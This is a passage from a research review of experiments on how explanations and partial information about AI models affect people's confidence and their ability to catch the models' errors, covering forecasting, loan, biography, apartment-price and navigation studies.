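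Two larger experiments gave different groups different kinds of support. Each participant saw ten problems, and the AI was right on six. Cohen and colleagues measured error recovery, or how often people reached the correct answer when the AI was wrong. Among 100 students solving the visual puzzles, seeing the AI's answer improved accuracy over working alone, but adding text, heatmaps or probabilities for each option did not improve it significantly further. Recovery was highest among students who saw probabilities, but the comparison fell short of significance (p = .055), so the current version of the paper, revised in November 2026, treats the difference as descriptive. The researchers chose the puzzles separately for each kind of support to keep the AI's accuracy equal, so differences between the groups may partly reflect the puzzles.

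The result was different for 80 students who answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Explanations from ChatGPT-5 produced the highest accuracy and the highest error recovery, ahead of expert-written explanations and probabilities. (The paper prints the same test statistic for both outcomes, so one may be an error.) Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem, whereas with the puzzles the reader had to translate words back into shapes. The probabilities were also less useful here because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high one to a wrong answer. It may also matter for disclosure that the researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every option, including those it rejected. A reader could therefore compare the cases for four answers, which a bank's list of reasons for refusal doesn't allow.

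Confidence can also rise when the information is easier to use. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who check the work of an AI agent that browses the web to answer questions. The standard interface lists the agent's steps, with screenshots and summaries. The researchers built a clearer one that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used each interface to judge four results, two right and two wrong.

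Average confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60 on a seven-point scale, and accuracy from 72.9% to 77.1%. The second figure looks like a small improvement in error detection, but it isn't one. The percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report are enough to work out how many judgements fell into each category:

| | Standard interface | Clearer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
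| Right results wrongly rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when an error was found | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when an error was missed | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when a right result was accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Reviewers found the same number of errors with either interface, but found them faster with the clearer one (230 seconds on average, down from 271). The whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false challenges. The confidence results in the last two rows are more worrying. With the standard interface, people who accepted a wrong result were much less sure than people who accepted a right one, so a supervisor could have sent the low-confidence approvals for a second look. With the clearer interface, that difference disappeared. These figures are based on only 11 missed errors per interface and are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the overall effect on confidence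 is −1.19 to 2.51 standard deviations, and the interval for missed errors is 0.01 to 1.88.

The new interface's annotations could account for this, because the researchers wrote them by hand from the agent's own reasoning. If that reasoning wrongly counted a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick. One participant accepted results because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. In an earlier round with 12 other people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had noticed that those who accepted wrong results often justified this by saying the process looked reasonable. Reviewers found 39% of errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements, though the tasks were not balanced between the two.

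### Reading in what an explanation leaves out

An explanation could make people too confident if they draw conclusions from it that it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, and showed them explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. Each person saw four kinds of explanation: a chart of how important each input is overall, a plot of how the prediction changes as two inputs vary, a counterfactual, and the model itself as an equation or a decision tree. All the explanations were accurate, because the models were simple enough to explain exactly.

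For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to tell whether one statement was true, but not the other. For example, the importance chart showed how much each input mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, so participants couldn't infer from it whether raising someone's body mass index and insulin would increase that risk.

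People understood what the explanations contained far better than what they left out. They correctly judged 85% of the statements that the explanation settled when they saw the two-input plot, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the full model. On statements that the explanation left open, the best result was 39%, with the counterfactual. The paper's regression estimates roughly 20% to 27% for the other three kinds of explanation, which is worse than choosing among the three possible answers at random. The two-input plot and the importance chart, which people understood best, also misled them the most. People who did well on the settled statements did no better on the open ones.

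Feature disclosure may lead applicants to read a credit score's general weights as the reasons for their own refusal. Xuan and colleagues cite work by Chromik and colleagues, who found people making the opposite mistake of generalising from an explanation of one output to the whole model.

Participants who thought the explanation settled the open statements tended to be more confident than those who realised it couldn't. The difference was significant for the importance chart and the full model, but not for the plot or the counterfactual. Average confidence was 67 out of 100 for the open statements and 72 for the settled ones, so participants barely noticed when the explanation didn't contain the answer.

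Confusion may explain part of this result, including some of the correct answers. People who were confused may have chosen "cannot infer" to say that they didn't know, and would naturally have reported low confidence. The study also had no group without explanations, so it shows how confidence relates to over-reading but can't show how much an explanation raises confidence.

### Agreeing with what the reviewer already believed

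*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) proposes a different mechanism and tests it with professionals doing their normal work. Counsellors at a European public employment agency assess newly registered people as being at low, medium or high risk of long-term unemployment. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres saw a model's assessment, kept it or replaced it with their own, and rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. At three of the centres, they also saw the six features that contributed most to the model's assessment according to SHAP, a popular method that averages each feature's effect over combinations of the others.

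Wan and colleagues expected counsellors to be more confident when the list contained things they already regarded as causes of unemployment. The researchers inferred these beliefs from the counsellors' own assessments. If counsellors regularly gave a higher rating to people on a certain benefit, for example, this suggested that they saw the benefit as a strong cause. Counsellors were more confident when the explanation named such causes than in other cases.

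A counsellor who thinks that older people struggle to find work may treat "aged 56 or over" on the list as independent support for that view. But the list only shows what moved the model's output, and Wan and colleagues stress that people easily mistake this for an account of what causes unemployment. Even a real pattern in the data would not be independent support if the counsellor had learned it from the same kinds of past cases used to train the model. The counsellor can then become more confident in the errors that both the counsellor and the model are prone to make.

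The layout of the list may have made this more likely. For a high-risk prediction, counsellors saw only features that raised the risk, and for a low-risk prediction only features that lowered it, much like the people in Gehlbach's experiment who read one side of the argument. Only medium-risk predictions came with both kinds, three features that raised the risk and three that lowered it.

This study is unusually relevant because the counsellors could override real assessments. However, Wan and colleagues randomised job centres rather than individual counsellors, and with three centres in each group, a local difference could be mistaken for an effect of explanations. They argue that this is unlikely given the pattern of their results.

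### Experiments that found no effect

In *Influence of the algorithm's reliability and transparency in the user's decision-making process* (Zanwar, 2023), 61 people, most of them medical students or professionals, estimated the probability that skin lesions were melanomas while seeing an algorithm's estimates. One group learned what criteria the algorithm used, how its developers had trained and tested it, and how often it erred, while the other group learned nothing about it. Participants' confidence in their own estimates averaged 3.57 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .207). Their confidence in the algorithm's estimates did not differ significantly either.

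Before seeing any cases, the informed group said they understood the algorithm better. That could be a small illusion of explanatory depth or a fair report of what they had just read. But they weren't measurably more confident about particular lesions. General facts about training may be too remote from an individual case to affect confidence in it. However, with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

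A stronger null result comes from Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, who asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. Everyone saw the verdict, the system's stated certainty and two documents that they could open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain, and a control group saw only the verdict and certainty restated in a sentence. Participants then chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research, and rated their confidence in that choice. The kind of explanation affected neither their confidence nor how often they used the verdict. (The same experiment is the user study in Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), so the two count as one result.)

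Differences in how many documents people opened probably explain much of this result. The control group opened all the available documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that read explanations. People who read an explanation therefore felt as sure as the control group after looking at less evidence. The explanations may have given them some of the confidence that the control group got from reading the documents. The experiment can't confirm this, but it does show that groups can report equal confidence after reviewing decisions differently.

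The options people are given also matter. Doing more research is a cautious option, because people can be confident that a question needs more work without having a view on the answer or saying that the AI is wrong. A refused applicant who files an appeal has to go further and argue that the decision was wrong.

These results fit with the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which a small rise in confidence in a transparent model's predictions did not recur. In at least one other experiment, extra information lowered confidence. Confidence seems to rise most reliably when readers get a plausible account of the particular output, as they did from GPT-4's explanations and the checklist of requirements. It seems less likely to rise when the disclosure is general or when everyone already has the underlying evidence. This remains a conjecture because the tasks in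 these studies differ in many other ways.

### The effect of seeing an answer

An explanation always comes with the decision it explains, and seeing an answer can change people's confidence even without an explanation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. In five experiments, 3,132 people could answer or decline to answer six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a little-known animation. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers had instructed to answer briefly. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong.

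In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. A repeat of the experiment used stored AI answers to rule out technical failures, and the rates were 44% and 3%. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, the rates were 35% and 1%.

The second experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the AI, people answered 28% of the questions correctly and their average confidence was 29.6, so confidence nearly matched accuracy. Access to the AI's brief, mostly wrong answers raised average confidence to 75.9 and lowered accuracy to 10%, a gap of about 66 points. People with the AI answered more questions than the other group but got fewer right, so they must have accepted some wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right.

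Paying for accuracy helped a little. Some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. In the second experiment, they consulted the AI less often (4.9 times out of six, down from 5.4) and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%, but their average confidence was still 73.5. When the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question in the third experiment, people with access to the AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, while people without access declined 41%.

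Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the AI would fail on so that nobody could defend following it as sensible delegation. This makes the results clear but also exaggerates the overconfidence. Someone who has found AI systems right about three-quarters of the time, and doesn't know these questions were chosen to make the AI fail, has good reason to be 75% confident in the AI's answers. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers as much. The experiments do show that a short answer was enough to raise confidence.

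An experiment that compares people who see an answer and its explanation with people who see neither can't separate the explanation's effect from the answer's. The staged experiment by Cohen and colleagues separated the two effects on accuracy, and the whole gain came with the answer. Warren and colleagues gave everyone the verdict, varied only the explanation, and found no difference in confidence. Hong and Roth showed GPT-4's original answer in both phases, so the rise they measured can't come from that answer, although it may partly come from repetition. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also showed the agent's result in both interfaces.

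Reviewers always see the decision they are reviewing, so the relevant comparison is between seeing it with an explanation and seeing it without one. Any confidence that comes from seeing the decision itself will be there whatever else an institution discloses. In the film experiments, this was mostly confidence in going along with the AI, which is unlikely to lead people to challenge anything. A refused loan applicant may respond quite differently, because they know the case first-hand and have a reason to want the refusal to be wrong. None of these experiments measured the confidence of someone in that position.

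## When does knowing some of a model's workings hide its errors?

Learning about a model has helped reviewers find its mistakes in some tasks, and extra confidence would matter less there. But several experiments that showed people a model's inputs, weights or performance figures found no such benefit. In some of them, people who knew more about the model corrected its errors less.

### An apartment with three bathrooms

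Later studies took their question from four apartment-price experiments that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues first posted in 2018. In these experiments, 3,800 people estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, most of them with a model's help. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and those with a model all saw the same predicted prices. Only the presentation of the model differed. It used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and people saw either its weights or a black box.

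In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve apartments, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions best, missing by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. They had therefore learned something about how the model worked, but their own estimates for the ten ordinary apartments were not noticeably more accurate than those of people who saw a black box. Having a model at all made much more difference, since people with one misjudged the ordinary prices by $232,000 to $248,000, compared with $331,000 for people without one.

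The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so their price was far too high. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but they could measure how far people moved away from the model's figure. According to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, average estimates in the four groups ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. The two groups that saw the weights gave estimates more than $100,000 higher than the two that saw a black box, so they corrected the error less. In a second experiment, the researchers cut all the prices to a tenth, closer to typical US prices, and found the same pattern.

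This result is strange because the weights were themselves evidence of the error. Anyone who read the two-input model could see that it ignored the number of bedrooms, which was shown on the same screen. Yet people who couldn't see the weights made the larger correction.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. One was information overload, since people busy with the weights might not notice the odd layout. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. People made their final estimate with their own guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who knew the weights had guessed the prediction well, and because it was too high, so was their guess. Those with a black box had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

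In the third experiment, people priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, then revised their estimates. The difference between the clear and black-box groups disappeared. That fits both explanations, since these people could study each apartment without distraction and also had their own earlier price in front of them.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step. Half the participants saw a red message about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the model's weights again corrected it less, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. With the message, people corrected the model more, and the difference between clear and black-box models disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the difference was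 no longer significant (p = .101), though some of it may have remained.

"Overload" may be too strong a word for this. The fourth experiment used only the two-input model, which gives people very little to read, and in the earlier experiments the number of inputs had no strong effect on whether people corrected the large error. The weights may have drawn attention away from the apartment. Showing eight weights did cause other problems, since people in that group were the worst at predicting the model's output and at pricing ordinary apartments.

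All of this concerns laypeople adjusting a number, which is a different task from deciding whether to dispute a refusal.

### Words that look biased and words that look relevant

Disclosure can also point reviewers towards a real cause for concern without improving their challenges. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to read 14 short online biographies and decide whether each one described a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each biography, which participants could follow or override.

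The researchers trained two models on separate vocabularies. One used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns and "husband" but also "dance" and "engineering". The researchers then picked biographies on which both models agreed. One group of participants saw the job-related words highlighted, another saw the gendered words, and a third saw no explanation. The recommendations were right for eight biographies and wrong for six. All six errors followed the gender stereotype. The models labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

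People who saw gendered words overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary of the study. The extra overrides did not clearly improve accuracy. Participants chose the right occupation 58.0% of the time with gendered words, 56.9% with job-related words and 59.5% with no explanation, and these differences could easily be chance. Accepting every recommendation would have been right 57.1% of the time, so in all three groups the overrides fixed about as many errors as they introduced.

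The highlights changed whose biographies people got wrong. Without explanations, people mislabelled 41% of female professors as teachers, but 22% of male professors. Gendered highlights cut that gap from about 19 points to 10, because people became more likely to label women as professors and men as teachers, whether or not the label was correct. Job-related highlights widened the gap, and people who saw them were less likely to correct the AI when it had wrongly called a man a professor. An auditor who looked only at the gap between men and women would conclude that gendered highlights had helped people find the biased errors, although the highlights had mostly replaced some errors with others.

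The highlighted words couldn't show which recommendations were wrong, because both sets accompanied the same recommendations. A model can discriminate without using any obviously gendered words, because many ordinary words appear more often in one gender's biographies. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by De-Arteaga and others in which women in male-dominated occupations were still misclassified more often after pronouns and other explicit signs of gender were removed. Conversely, a model that relies on "she" may classify a woman correctly. A reviewer who objects when gendered words are highlighted, and relaxes when they aren't, is therefore using an unreliable sign of error. The use of gender may be a good reason to complain even when the answer is right.

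Participants' sense of fairness was also a poor guide to the model's errors. After the task, the two groups with explanations rated the fairness of the AI's procedures from 1 to 5. The average was 3.53 for explanations with job-related words and 2.54 for those with gendered words. People who gave the lowest ratings had overridden 52% of recommendations and those who gave the highest had overridden 31%, but the balance of correct and incorrect overrides was similar. Given two models with the same outputs, an institution that wanted fewer challenges could exploit this by choosing the one whose explanations contained more acceptable words.

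### True details about a discriminatory model

An institution can also make a model look fair with true information that has little to do with how the model works. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested this with a deliberately discriminatory model. The model used only race and gender to predict whether candidates would pass the US bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass.

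The 83 participants each judged eight candidates. One group of 28 saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and some background, including the name of the prestigious university where the model's developers worked. A second group of 27 also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The remaining 28 saw all of that plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates.

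All this information was correct, and the researchers chose it to mislead:

- The model was 93.7% accurate, which sounds impressive, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.
- The charts covered grades and test scores, which suggested that the model used them.
- The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which made it harder to notice that the model failed all Black men.

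People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups combined. Overreliance, measured as a share of errors, was 89.3% in the group that saw everything and 75.3% in the others. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information raised a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other groups. Nobody worked out what the model used, and only three people came close to a partial answer.

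These percentages are imprecise because each group had fewer than 30 people. Participants given the least information rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 out of 7, significantly lower than the 4.8 in both other groups. But ratings of its gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. Participants saw the charts and the similar candidates together, so the experiment can't show which of them raised agreement. It also used only one extreme model and eight candidates, which makes it hard to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere.

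The study isn't evidence against feature disclosure as such, because no group saw a list of the inputs the model actually used. A list of only race and gender, shorter than anything the participants saw, would probably have exposed the model at once.

### Trust and felt responsibility

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, propose two reasons why explanations might lead people to accept a model's errors. Explanations could make the system seem more competent, and they could make people feel that the system is responsible for the result, which gives them less reason to check it.

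In the experiment, 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave their own answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change theirs. About half also saw a local explanation listing the features that had most influenced the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, each person switched from a correct answer to a wrong one about once across the twelve cars, and from a wrong answer to a correct one 0.6 times.

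The paper's main analysis is about how transparent the AI seemed to each participant. Among participants who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches (a coefficient of −0.255). But participants who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful switches (+0.428 together). Overall, greater perceived transparency was associated with more harmful switches (a net coefficient of +0.173).

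These coefficients describe people's impressions, and the explanations themselves had much less measurable effect. Receiving an explanation had correlations of about 0.10 with trust, felt responsibility and harmful switching, each too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people. Participants also answered the questions about trust and responsibility after judging the cars, so people who had often deferred to the AI may have decided afterwards that it was competent. The experiment therefore makes the two proposed routes plausible but doesn't show that explanations trigger them.

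### Overload, apparent competence and omission

Partial information about a model can hide an error by distracting reviewers from the case, by making the model seem competent, or by leaving out the factor that matters. These causes can operate together, but the experiments support some more strongly than others.

The apartment studies are the best evidence for overload, or at least distraction, because a message about the odd layout largely removed the harm. Apparent competence explains those results less well, because the under-correction recurred in the second experiment but the small rise in confidence in the clear model did not.

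The main evidence for apparent competence comes from Correll and colleagues. Trust scores averaged 16.8 in the group with the least information and 25.3 in the group with the most. The model's real inputs were missing for everyone, so omission may explain why nobody identified them, but it can't explain why agreement differed between the groups. Overload might explain that difference, since the researchers deliberately crowded the fullest display. They didn't test whether pointing to the pattern in the predictions would have undone the effect. Matschak and colleagues found a correlation between trust and harmful switching, which is weaker evidence for apparent competence.

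The highlights in the biography study don't show which job-related words stand in for gender. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested what happens when people learn about that kind of link. They had 350 people predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model biased against women. The model used gender directly for some participants and the applicant's university for others, with women's colleges counting against applicants. In each set of ten applicants, it predicted repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women.

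Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had pushed the prediction up or down. When the chart included gender, they were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair. When it showed the applicant's university instead, it made no significant difference, and some participants accepted the bias as a judgement of quality. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

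After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had favoured men. They also told some people in the university groups which colleges were associated with women. People who had the charts and learned about the colleges then rated the model as less fair and predicted repayment for more women, as one would expect if not knowing the link between college and gender had been the problem. However, predictions for women also rose among people who had the charts but were told only that the model was biased and, in general terms, that inputs can stand in for race or gender. This general warning may have caused much of the increase.

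The charts led people to predict repayment for fewer women even though they showed gender, so omission can't fully explain the problem. Gendered highlights had the opposite effect in the biography study. The difference may be because the loan charts mixed gender with other inputs, and people added up the bars. One participant agreed that a woman would repay late because there were more negatives than positives, although the balance would have been positive without gender. Decisions were also not significantly fairer with both charts and warnings than with neither.

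The loan study can't show whether people caught more wrong predictions, because Goyal and colleagues assigned genders to real loan records so that women repaid less often. Predictions that followed the bias therefore tended to count as accurate. When people with the university charts began predicting repayment for more women, their measured accuracy fell by about 1%.

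## When does partial information help reviewers find errors?

A list of a model's inputs can help reviewers notice relevant facts that the model did not consider. Reviewers who know such a fact have a specific reason to depart from the model's answer, and they have less reason to do so if the list covers everything they know. The best evidence that people can use a list this way comes from experiments in which they adjusted an algorithm's sales forecasts.

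### Knowing what the algorithm left out

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked people online to predict demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They suspected that people would take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, whether or not they knew something the algorithm didn't. They call this naïve advice weighting.

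An invented example shows why it causes trouble. A shop manager has to forecast sales of paper plates and batteries, and an algorithm predicts 100 of each. The manager knows that a street party will add 40 packs to plate sales. The manager has no special information about batteries, only a hunch that sales will be high.

| Invented example | Paper plates | Batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's prediction | 100 | 100 |
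| Manager's own prediction | 140 | 120 |
| Average of the two | 120 | 110 |
| Actual sales | 140 | 100 |

The average is 20 too low for plates and 10 too high for batteries. No other constant weight would fix both forecasts, because giving the manager's predictions more weight improves the forecast for plates but worsens the one for batteries. The manager needs to ignore the algorithm for plates and follow it for batteries. In a review, the mistake with the plates would be like missing an error, and the mistake with the batteries would be like challenging a correct decision.

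Participants in the first experiment tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In the second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues taught people which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This reduced prediction error by 25%, because people became better at judging when and how to depart from the algorithm.

If the manager's list named past sales, price and season, it would show that the algorithm had no information about the party. If the list included local events, the prediction of 100 might already allow for the party, in which case adding 40 would count it twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of overlap mathematically. In its model, the effect of an AI's recommendation depends on how much it adds to what the person already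 knows and on how well the person combines the two. One way to combine them badly is correlation neglect, treating sources that share information as if they were independent.

A third experiment discouraged averaging and had people use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which reduced prediction error by 34%. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, had already given a reason to expect this. Someone who makes a whole forecast has to interpret the sales history as well as the private information, and makes random mistakes with both. Someone who estimates only the adjustment for the party leaves the sales history to the algorithm. Ibrahim and colleagues proved that estimating only the adjustment is more accurate for people who make these mistakes, and that the two methods are equally good for perfectly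 consistent forecasters. The advantage grows as people become more erratic with the sales history, and shrinks as they become more erratic with their private information. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

However, a partial correction helps more in forecasting than in reviewing a refusal. A manager who raises the forecast for plates from 100 to 130 has removed most of the error, but a loan officer who becomes somewhat more favourable to an applicant changes nothing unless the officer overrides the refusal. We therefore can't infer from the 25% figure how many more wrong decisions a reviewer would catch.

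Studies of people at work confirm that private information can be valuable. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists performed better on average when they had contextual information that the AI lacked, but not when they had the AI's predictions. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues at a US chain of car-parts shops. Letting people adjust the forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The benefit was larger for parts with little sales history, where the algorithm had less data, and for parts with high profit margins and those from large suppliers.

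The same introduction summarises a field experiment by Wang and colleagues on loan applications, which is closer to the review of individual decisions. Human evaluators worked with algorithms in four settings that differed in how much information the decisions required and whether the evaluators learned the algorithm's rationale. People and algorithms together did better than either alone in all four, so disclosing the rationale wasn't necessary for the benefit. The gain was larger when evaluators noticed contradictions in the algorithm's behaviour and overrode it because of them.

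### Extra knowledge that changes little

Knowing that a fact is missing helps little if that fact rarely changes the answer. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and showed how many in ten people with each attribute earned more than that amount. Participants made their own prediction, then chose whether to use it or an AI's. Half of them chose without seeing the AI's prediction.

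Zhang and colleagues gave half the participants predictions from a model that ignored marital status, the most important attribute. They told these participants about the omission and marked marital status in each profile as "extra information for you". This made no significant difference to how often people chose the AI's prediction (p = .792) or to the overall accuracy of their final answers. The omission seemed to change how accuracy varied with the AI's confidence, but that difference disappeared when the researchers compared people's final accuracy with the AI's.

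The model without marital status was right 83% of the time, compared with 84% for the full model. Although marital status was the most important single attribute, the other seven evidently contained most of the same information. Knowing marital status therefore gave participants little reason to override the AI.

Participants were also worse at the task than the AI. On the cases selected for the study, many of them difficult, people working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so even participants who knew that the AI was unsure had no better answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one additional attribute may not have given people enough of an advantage. Only 36 people worked with each model, too few to rule out a modest effect. Participants also had to choose between two predictions, so they couldn't make the small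 adjustments that the demand-forecasting task allowed.

Another nine people saw charts of how much each attribute contributed to the AI's prediction. The charts didn't improve their final accuracy or help them tell when to trust the AI. Being married was often the main reason for predicting a high income, and it looks like a sensible reason even when the AI is unsure.

### A rule the aid already takes into account

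Disclosure can also stop people from raising an objection that the system already accounts for. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked 72 psychology students to steer a simulated ship to avoid a collision. The students had learned that the ship that gives way should pass behind the other, which in this task meant turning right. An automated aid recommended which way to turn, and sometimes it recommended left because that was safer overall. The aid was wrong in 4 of the 32 scenarios that required a turn.

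Before the students started, the researchers told them that the aid considered the distance between the ships, how far the ship would stray from its course, and the collision rules. They didn't explain how the aid combined these factors. A student who thinks the aid has overlooked the rules will naturally reject a left turn, while one who knows that the aid has considered them can infer that something else outweighed them.

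Pharmer and colleagues compared the results with an earlier study by Wickens and others, in which the aid did not consider the rules. Students followed 72% of turn recommendations, up from 66% in the earlier study. They followed 61% of correct recommendations to turn left, up from 48%, and 68% of wrong recommendations, down from 85%. When they overrode a correct recommendation, they still kept the ships further apart than people in the earlier study had.

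Both kinds of mistake were less common than in the earlier study, but the comparison is weak because the aid had changed along with the instructions, and either change could explain the better results. The paper is also inconsistent about the earlier study. According to its introduction, people in that study followed 63% of recommendations to turn left, and by that figure there was no improvement on left turns. The informed students could barely tell good advice from bad. They rejected 32% of wrong recommendations and 28% of correct ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

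The second experiment was a proper comparison of a different kind of information. All 56 students learned about the three factors, and half also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation. The researchers made the aid err more often on the harder problems:

| Difficulty | Confidence shown to half the students | Recommendations that were right | Recommendations followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
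| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 80.6% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73.4% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64.3% |

The confidence ratings did not help students. Those who saw them followed 60.6% of wrong recommendations, compared with 51.3% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. There was also no significant difference in how often the two groups followed correct recommendations. One possible reason is that the ratings ranked the problems correctly by how reliable the advice was, but greatly understated the differences in reliability. Advice rated 78% was always correct, while advice rated 67% was correct only a little more than half the time. A student who took the ratings at face value would have had little reason to treat the two differently.

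Students in this experiment rejected wrong advice more often than correct advice. Both groups knew the three factors, so the experiment can't show whether knowing them helped.

### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

The uncrewed-vehicle experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested the same people at two levels of transparency, which makes it a cleaner test. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An automated adviser recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, students saw how important the adviser considered each factor. For the other half, they also saw which route conditions, such as rain, it had considered and how it expected them to affect each vehicle.

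With the fuller display, students were better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, decided faster, and found the work less demanding. But the improvement in accuracy came from accepting correct advice more often, so they made fewer false challenges. The study's discussion does not list better rejection of wrong advice among the gains in accuracy.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), an earlier experiment with a similar task, shows this pattern. People wrongly challenged 12% of correct recommendations with a moderately transparent display and 6% with a highly transparent one. The display had no overall effect on how often they rejected wrong recommendations. As a hypothetical example, if people caught 60% of the errors with either display, their sensitivity (d′) would still rise from 1.43 to 1.81 with the more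 transparent one, because they made fewer false challenges.

With the highly transparent display, people also rejected fewer wrong recommendations from a more reliable system than from a less reliable one. They may not have examined the details closely when they expected the advice to be right. If so, reviewers are least likely to use the information when a generally reliable system makes one of its rare errors.

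In other experiments, transparency helped less or did harm. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), an explanation raised people's trust in an automated aid from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale but made no difference to how often they followed wrong recommendations, which was 71% of the time. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that more transparency led people to reject fewer wrong recommendations and made them worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

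Reviews disagree about whether transparency helps. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and others in which transparency had a large positive effect on accuracy. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022) describes a review of five experiments in which more transparency did not consistently improve performance. Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure success. The systems in these tasks are right most of the time, so anything that makes people accept more recommendations is likely to raise overall accuracy, even if they find no more errors.

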